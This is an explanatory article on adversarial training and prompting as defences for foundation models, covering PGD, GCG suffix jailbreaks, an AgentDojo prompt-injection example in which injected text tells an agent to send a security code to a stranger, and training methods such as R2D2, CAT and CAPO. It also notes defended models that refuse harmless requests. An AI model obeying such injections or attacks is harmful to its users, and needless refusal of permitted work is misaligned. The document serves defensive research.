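# Adversarial training and prompting as ways to make foundation models robust

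## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and prompting explained

Adversarial training and prompting are two ways of making a foundation model harder to attack. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, such as a language model or one that handles both images and text. Adversarial training updates the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on attacked inputs so that it learns to respond correctly to them. Prompting changes only the model's input at run time, for instance by adding a warning or a few worked examples. Both aim to improve robustness, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as a system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy.

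### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model errs or misbehaves. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern to add to the pixels of each one. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person could hardly see the difference, yet AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich".

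The choice of pattern matters far more than its strength. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. A calculated change less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Language models have the same weakness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into spam filters and attacked them by adding ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to the end of an email. A filter that labels the original email correctly gives the opposite label when the right ten tokens, often gibberish, are added, although a person would judge both versions the same way.

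### What the attacker wants and can do

Whether a model counts as robust depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that no experiment can properly test a defence without one. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute with them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues think that in both cases the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because defenders can't count on keeping its design secret.

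A static attack is written in advance and does not adjust to the model or its defence. The opposite is an adaptive attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this term has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers usually mean an attack designed around a defence the attacker knows, while security researchers mean one in which the attacker queries the target repeatedly and refines the attack each time. A serious attacker may well do both.

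For language models, the attacker's position matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and the defence works if the model refuses.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, message or tool output that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for such agents, pairs ordinary requests with hostile ones. In one pair, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the injected text tells the agent to send a security code to a stranger. An agent that stops when it reads the injected text protects the code but doesn't answer the user. To do both,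 it has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the genuine data around it to count the appointments.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it is hard even to define what it would mean for a language model never to explain how to build explosives, let alone check it, because a user can split the request into harmless-looking questions. They are answering the argument that jailbreaks are the easy case because this rule applies in every context, whereas an image classifier must never label a cat as guacamole but must still label guacamole correctly.

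Attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, so lower is better for the defender. Papers calculate it differently. Howe and colleagues include only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, because a mistake on any other input might reflect a weak model rather than a successful attack. Debenedetti and colleagues use pairs of a user task and an injected task as test cases, and count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the injected task.

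A low attack success rate is weak evidence by itself that a model is robust. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero, and one too weak to follow the attacker's instructions may come close. In AgentDojo's first tests, on 2024 models, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. So researchers also report benign utility, which is how well the model does its ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it. For agents, they add utility under attack, which is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.

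### Adversarial training as a two-level problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta,x,y)\,\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad W(\theta,x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

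It reads most easily from the inside out:

- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker makes to $x$.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance every change that moves no pixel by more than a limit $\varepsilon$.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for $x+\delta$ gets further from $y$.
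- $\max$ picks out the largest loss that any allowed change can cause, and $W$ is a name for that worst-case loss.
- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average of those largest losses over pairs $(x,y)$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\min$ is the search for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

The maximisation is the inner attack, and the minimisation is the training. In practice the two alternate. The trainer attacks the current model on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights on the attacked versions, and then attacks again, because the old attacks fit the previous weights.

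If the loss stays small even at the maximum, no allowed attack can fool the model on that data. This guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it assumes that the inner attack found the true maximum, which is usually too hard to compute exactly for a large network.

The inner attack that Mądry and colleagues settled on is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near $x$ and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. It moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result lies outside the allowed set, it goes back to the nearest point inside, an operation with the name projection and the symbol $\Pi$. Then it repeats:

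$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

(The method climbs the loss. The "descent" in the name refers to the loss with a minus sign in front.)

Suppose a linear classifier has four inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, predicting class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. The correct class is A, and an attacker may shift each input by at most 0.1.

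| Input | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Attacked value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | | −0.3 |

The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The total falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, and the label flips from A to B. PGD with a step size of 0.06 reaches the same point in two steps. The first brings the total to −0.1. The second would move every input 0.12 from its original value, which exceeds the limit, so the projection reduces each change to 0.1. A single full step is enough on a linear model because the direction never changes. PGD takes small steps because the direction shifts along the way on a deep network.

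The outer level adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked input. Under the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the total, the attack has raised the loss from 0.60 to 0.85. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent multiplies each attacked input by 0.57, the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, and adds the result to the corresponding weight. The weights become 1.23, −1.83, 1.17 and −0.77. The original input now totals 0.49, but its worst allowed version totals −0.01, which is still barely wrong. A second round of attack and update raises the worst-case total to 0.24, so with those weights no shift of 0.1 or less per input can flip this example.

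### Early history in vision

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small digit classifier on a mix of ordinary training data and a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on ordinary test images was below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network with standard regularisation alone. This result concerns ordinary accuracy more than resistance to attack. Finding each adversarial example required a slow optimisation routine, which made larger experiments impractical.

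*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) removed that obstacle. It explained adversarial examples with the same arithmetic as the table above. The effect on the total grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input can stay tiny. With 400 inputs and weights of the same average size, shifting each input by 0.001 would do the same damage as shifting each of four inputs by 0.1. If deep networks behave roughly linearly, one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient should fool them too, and it did. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, needed little enough computation that new adversarial examples could be generated throughout training.

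In their digit experiments, training half on clean and half on attacked images cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so almost all of the gain came from choosing changes that cause errors.

But Goodfellow and colleagues had tested with the same kind of attack they trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the allowed change is large, networks trained on the one-step attack overfit to its narrow range of examples and have no resistance to PGD. A model trained on a weak attack can therefore look robust when tested on that attack but fail against a stronger one.

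They trained against PGD instead. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The resulting network was much harder to fool, but it still classified only 45.8% of images correctly under a longer PGD attack of 20 steps. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Rando and colleagues describe even this well-defined problem, robustness to small changes of an image, as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

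### Why text is harder

PGD relies on small changes to continuous values, such as moving a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and the inner maximisation becomes a search over combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible values.

The standard method for this search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with arbitrary tokens at the end of the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist promising single-token swaps, tests those on the model, keeps the best and repeats. GCG is a discrete attack, meaning that it changes actual tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.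 The paper's alternative is a continuous attack, which changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents its tokens. These numbers can change by small amounts, so a method like PGD works again, but the result may not correspond to any text that a person could type.

A second difficulty is that text has no natural boundary for $\mathcal{S}$, and I would not expect faster search to fix this. For images, a small $\varepsilon$ is a sensible boundary because a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat when no pixel changes much. In text, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A jailbreak can be any prompt, such as a role-play, a long conversation or a string of nonsense, so whoever trains a language model on attacks must choose which ones to include. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found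 better attacks than automated methods did.

### Changing only the input

A prompting defence changes only the text given to the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe two common forms for agents. Spotlighting transforms untrusted text to signal where it came from. Prompt sandwiching places trusted reminders before and after the untrusted text. Both depend on the model following the defender's instructions over the attacker's, which is the ability the attacker is trying to subvert.

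A defender can also include a few example attacks in the prompt, with the right response to each, and hope that the model handles the next attack the same way. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any update to its weights.

The defender can also give the model more time to reason before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using OpenAI's reasoning models with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. They did this partly because $\mathcal{S}$ lacks a boundary. Adversarial training requires developers to know in advance what attackers might do, and they end up patching known attacks while attackers find new ones.

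In the formula, all these run-time methods hold $\theta$ fixed. The maximisation remains, because the attacker can still search for the worst input with the warning or the examples in place. These methods are more convenient for the defender, since anyone who can send text to a model can try a prompt on it, whereas adversarial training requires access to the weights and enough compute to run the inner attack many times. People who evaluate models often have neither, so they test prompts. This leaves open how much of the robustness gained by changing the weights a defender can get by changing only the input, and what an evaluator who has changed only the input can learn about the model from a failure or a success.

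## Training a language model on attacked text

The most direct way to apply adversarial training to language models is to run a text attack such as GCG in the inner loop, even though it is slow. Howe and colleagues did this with classifiers, where every input has one right answer and even very small models perform well. That let them repeat the experiment on models that differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. Chat models raise further problems, and an early attempt to make one more robust had almost no effect.

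### The procedure

The models come from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mostly in size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, but its developers have not released its training data. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that outputs one of two labels. After that change, the Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). The adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 billion to 7 billion.

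There were six tasks. Two are everyday ones: spotting spam, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Two ask which of two conversations shows the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. The last two are artificial, and ask whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer. Each model first learned its task from 20,000 ordinary examples. Then adversarial training began, in rounds:

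1. Attack a random subset of the training data with GCG, adding ten tokens to the end of each text. The search runs separately for every text and against the current version of the model.
2. Add 200 of these attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool that starts out empty.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data together, with at most 800 from the pool.
4. Train the model on those 1,000 examples.
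5. Save a copy of the model for later testing, and start the next round.

For a model with one billion parameters, the plan was eight rounds, and the mix changed like this:

| Round | Attacked examples in the pool | Drawn from the pool | Drawn from the clean data | GCG steps per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 22 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 43 |
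| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 64 |

The training set includes clean examples because a model trained only on attacked emails could get worse at ordinary ones. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the same project, gives this reason for mixing the two. With the mix, accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

Old attacks stay in the pool for a similar reason. A suffix from round 2 fits the weights of round 2, but the model may no longer resist it after six more updates, and an attacker could still use it. Keeping old attacks also gives the trainer more examples, since the search takes a lot of compute and yields only 200 new ones per round. From the fifth round on, the pool holds more examples than the trainer needs, so Howe and colleagues sample from it, favouring attacks that are recent and still cause a high loss. They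 rank the examples by recency and by loss, then average the two ranks. An example about 140 places lower is half as likely to be selected.

The values in the last column of the table rise because the model would soon stop learning from attacks of a fixed strength. After a few rounds the model resists nearly every attack of the original strength, so the trainer has to search harder to find its remaining mistakes.

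### How far attack success fell

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The gain also held when Howe and colleagues ran GCG for 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training.

In one of their comparisons, an attack on a Pythia spam filter succeeded half the time before adversarial training, using a millionth of the compute that had gone into the model's pretraining (its original training on broad text). Adversarial training reduced the success rate to less than 10%. It used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about as much as ten such attacks.

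Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia film-review classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues (2024) report that chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

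Adversarial training made the trend much clearer. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because every step of attack and training takes more compute on a larger model. A large model therefore has an advantage when examples are scarce, as they are when people write the attacks by hand. If a computer generates the attacks, the limit is compute, and a smaller model reaches the same robustness with less of it.

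*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the public Pythia data with a method fixed in advance. It found that the adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training but ten times as much for pretraining, so adversarial training compute shrinks relative to pretraining compute as models grow. Because the reanalysis uses the same runs, it can check the original analysis but cannot show whether the experiment would replicate. Canale also notes that Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest models and five for the largest, to keep the total compute similar, and this could have affected the exponent.

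The 2024 account also reported that smaller models level off at a higher attack success rate than larger ones. The difference probably came from stopping training too early, since smaller models also got below 5% when they trained for longer under the later recipe.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

A real attacker could use a method other than GCG or add text somewhere other than the end, so Howe and colleagues tested their GCG-trained models on other attacks.

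Howe and colleagues began with BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. Models of all sizes resisted BEAST roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. This was a fairly easy test, because Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with smaller settings than its inventors had, which made it faster but weaker.

It is harder to generalise from a weak attack to a strong one. Training on suffixes of random tokens cut GCG's success rate against the small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped the large ones less. The 2024 version reported the opposite, that only the larger models gained, but it covered fewer sizes and tested with a much shorter GCG search. It is therefore unclear whether larger models generalise better from weak attacks. In both versions, random tokens were a poor substitute for GCG in training.

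Moving the added text made a bigger difference. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size resisted reliably. (This last test was so expensive that Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed.)

Larger models may have learned a rule such as "if the final ten tokens look odd, ignore them", which is a guess in the 2024 account that would explain this pattern. This rule would work against any attack that produces an odd ending, including BEAST. It might also work against odd text near the end, but not against odd text at the start. The set $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max formula contained only ten-token endings during training, and robustness decreased as attacks became less similar to those endings.

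### Who gains when both sides spend more

A figure such as "below 5%" describes a model and an attack budget together, because attack success keeps rising as the attacker spends more. For the models without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues fitted the relation

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. While success is still rare, doubling the compute multiplies the success rate by about $2^a$. Adversarial training lowers the curve, but success still rises smoothly along it.

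The defender can spend more too. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needs to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. Call the attacker's compute $A$ and the defender's $D$. If the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

and $s$ is the offence-defence slope. Doubling the training multiplies the attacker's cost by $2^{s}$. At a slope of 1, the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their compute.

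The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute used for training would mean the attacker needed only 41% more compute to succeed as often as before, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The slope was even lower when the attacker switched to BEAST or moved the attack text away from the end of the prompt.

For larger models, the whole line shifts in the defender's favour, partly because every attack has to query the model and queries to a larger model take more compute. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it, as Howe and colleagues point out. But the trend would have to hold far beyond 12 billion parameters, and attackers would have to find nothing more efficient than GCG.

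The defender spends $D$ once and is then better protected against every attacker. An attacker spends $A$ on each input, because GCG here searches for a new suffix every time. Those searches would add up for a spammer with a million emails to send, but might not deter someone who needs one particular message to get through.

### Why a chat model is a different problem

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers. They also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, without adding to whatever safety training the developer had done. The robustness of these models to the GCG attack rose steadily with size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

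Results differ for other attacks. *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), covers six model families with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within families. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) partly reconciles the two findings. It found that going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave Qwen2.5 chat models strong protection against GCG but left them almost as vulnerable to JailBroken, an attack that needs much less compute. The trend for GCG may therefore hold only for similar compute-intensive searches, which most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot don't run.

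Success is also harder to measure than it is for a spam filter, whose labels are right or wrong. Whether a chat model has given harmful help is a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on replies that stay on the subject of a harmful request but contain nothing an attacker could use. The HarmBench judge marked 90.6% of these as harmful, compared with 96.2% of genuinely harmful replies. People could tell the two apart. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how actionable the replies were, they rated the useless ones 1.50 and the harmful ones 3.38. The choice of judge can greatly change a result. For one defended model under one attack, the attack success rate was 98% according to one judge and 12.7% according to another, which was told to count only usable help.

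The inner attack also becomes less exact. With two labels, making the wrong one more likely is the same as making the right one less likely, so the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. A chat model has countless possible replies, so an attacker using GCG picks one harmful opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide", and searches for a suffix that makes those exact words likely. The search can miss a suffix that gets the model to help in other words. Even a perfect search would therefore miss some of the worst cases that the min-max formula requires.

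Finally, if most of the attacked examples call for a refusal, a chat model can get a low loss on them by refusing everything.

### Early attempts with chat models

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran into several of these problems within months of GCG's publication. They wanted to adversarially train a chat model with 7 billion parameters, but the inner attack was too slow because generating a single GCG string could take hours, even on several graphics processors.

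Researchers used harmful prompts that people had written earlier to provoke bad behaviour from a language model. Training on these alone soon produced a model that also refused harmless requests, so the researchers mixed the harmful prompts into ordinary instructions at a rate of one in five, with a stock refusal as the correct answer to each. After an existing chat model was trained on this mixture, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, and that of requests with an optimised suffix fell from 96% to 95%.

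This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because nobody attacked the model during training and the training data contained no suffixes like the ones in the test. The experiment does show that training on a fixed collection of handwritten prompts gave almost no protection against attacks by an optimiser.

Jain and colleagues also tried to train the model to avoid harmful answers by raising its loss on them, a technique called gradient ascent. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With a smaller share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token.

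Mazeika and colleagues produced the first version that worked for a chat model, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Running a single GCG attack from scratch took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so R2D2 spreads the attacks across training instead of running each one in full at every step. The trainer keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful opening that it should produce. At every training step, the trainer picks eight prompts, improves each with five more steps of GCG against the current model, trains on the results and returns them to the pool. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool is picked about 22 times and receives about 110 steps of GCG. To keep the attacks varied, the trainer resets a random fifth of the pool every 50 steps. Howe and colleagues' later method also keeps a pool, but it stores each attack as it was when the search ended.

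R2D2 trains on the sum of three losses. Let $x$ be the attack prompt, $t$ the harmful opening, and $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ the probability that the model produces that opening in reply:

- The "toward" loss, $-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$, is small when the model is likely to give a fixed refusal.
- The "away" loss, $-\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)$, is small when the harmful opening is unlikely. It directly opposes GCG, which tries to make that opening likely.
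- The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on a collection of harmless conversations, and it keeps the model useful.

The away loss, like the gradient ascent that had ruined Jain and colleagues' model, is meant to make harmful answers less likely, but it is safer because its push weakens as those answers become rare. The push from gradient ascent never weakens, whereas the away loss pushes on the log-probability in proportion to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful opening. This push is as strong as gradient ascent's at $p = 0.5$ and about a hundred times weaker at $p = 0.01$, which is a likely reason why R2D2's model could still hold a conversation.

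Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the open base model Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it also comes from Mistral 7B, and R2D2 builds on Zephyr's training code. The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the benchmark.

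The model trained with R2D2 gained less robustness against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. On average across all attacks, it ranked third, behind the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, neither of which was trained with R2D2. GCG couldn't lower its loss on the trained model even with more steps. But PAIR and TAP could still find prompts that worked, so GCG's failure alone is not reliable evidence that few remained. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that trainers may need to include several different kinds of attack.

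R2D2 seemed to reduce ordinary ability only modestly. The model trained with it scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, while the developer's chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5. A test like this can miss a tendency to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

### Work since 2025

Some newer defences still train on fixed text and have much the same weakness. The simplest one that Simko and colleagues tested takes about 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and trains the model until those answers are sufficiently unlikely. They then attacked the defended model with a second language model, which learned by trial and error which prompts worked. On Llama-3 8B, the defence reduced the attack success rate, averaged over four judges, only from 84.9% to 78.6%.

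Simko and colleagues got better results by adding to the training data useless answers of the kind that had fooled the judges. The model learned to avoid these too, but to prefer them to genuinely harmful answers when it failed. The success rate for an attacker who can adapt fell to 59.9%, and the remaining successes were less useful to the attacker.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, kept GCG in the training loop and asked how long its suffixes need to be. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but finding them takes more memory and time. The training objective is a simpler relative of R2D2's, a weighted sum of two parts:

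$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first part rewards a refusal when the prompt carries a GCG suffix, and the second rewards normal answers to normal instructions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The training does not use an away loss.

Across five open chat models, attack success rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attacker's suffix and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the suffixes used in training. If the attacker's suffix is four times as long, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long to keep the ratio the same. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

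Fu and colleagues also derive this ratio mathematically for a far simpler system, a transformer with one linear layer. It learns a regression task from examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last few examples by a limited amount. They prove an upper bound on the robust error that grows with the same ratio. This system only loosely resembles a chat model facing a jailbreak, so the experiments are better evidence for the rule.

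The result fits what Howe and colleagues found about position. A 120-token suffix is still a string of optimised tokens at the end of a prompt, so a defence learned on 20 tokens has a good chance of working against it too. Ten tokens at the start of the prompt are a much shorter attack, but they resemble the training data less. Searching for short suffixes takes less compute, but the trainer still has to run GCG throughout training. Continuous attacks avoid the search over tokens.

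## Training on perturbed embeddings and hidden states

A continuous attack shifts the numbers that represent the words of a request without changing the words. Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on such attacks, CAT (continuous adversarial training) and CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation). Other researchers applied the attack to deeper layers of the model or combined it with real text.

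### How the attack replaces the word search

Take a harmful request $x$ with $n$ tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, and the attacker adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each of these embeddings. No vector may be longer than $\varepsilon$, so each shifted embedding stays inside a ball of that radius around the original. The attacker wants one particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$, and repeats this step to make it more likely:

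$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{t})\right)$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer when it receives the shifted embeddings, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shortens any vector longer than $\varepsilon$. This is the PGD attack from the image experiments, except it pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer instead of away from the right one.

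An attack on embeddings or hidden states can follow the gradient directly, whereas GCG has to test hundreds of token swaps at each step. Xhonneux and colleagues use an attack with ten steps, and R2D2's inner attack needs about 130 times as many passes through the model.

The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average embedding length, for instance 0.05 for Mistral 7B. A shift of 5% is usually far too small to turn one token into another, and the attack never adds tokens, so it was not obvious that training on such inputs would help against GCG or a reworded request.

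### The losses of CAT and CAPO

With these shifted embeddings as the attacked inputs, CAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

where $y$ is the safe answer, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary request with its answer. There are seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

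R2D2 has the same three parts, but CAT's away loss is harsher. It uses the same gradient ascent that ruined Jain and colleagues' model, so Xhonneux and colleagues limit it with a cut-off. Once the loss has fallen past a set value, any further fall counts a thousandth as much. They also tried R2D2's gentler away loss but found no setting that left the model both robust and useful.

CAPO compares the model with its original version, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

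$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in front, but that sign belongs to a related loss, and the squared version works only without it.) The number $h$ measures how much more strongly the model prefers the safe answer under attack than the original model did without an attack. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the original model gave the safe answer ten times the probability of the harmful one, CAPO trains the attacked model to give it about 74 times the probability. The loss rises again if $h$ overshoots the target, and the comparison with the original model keeps the new model close to it, so Xhonneux and colleagues could leave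 out the ordinary conversations.

### Results on five small models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small, low-rank correction to each. The tests covered 40 HarmBench behaviours, so each behaviour counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN, one of the attacks, evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

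| Model | Training | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.8 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.3 |
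| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 40 or 60 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Training on shifted embeddings clearly helped against GCG, which attacks with real tokens. The results against PAIR, which rewords requests, were less consistent. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT. For R2D2, the rate is 40% in the paper's text but 60% in its table. The table labels the CAT version of Zephyr as CAPO, but the text and training settings describe CAT. PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time against the CAT version of Mistral, and its success rate against Phi-3-Mini was the same as before training.

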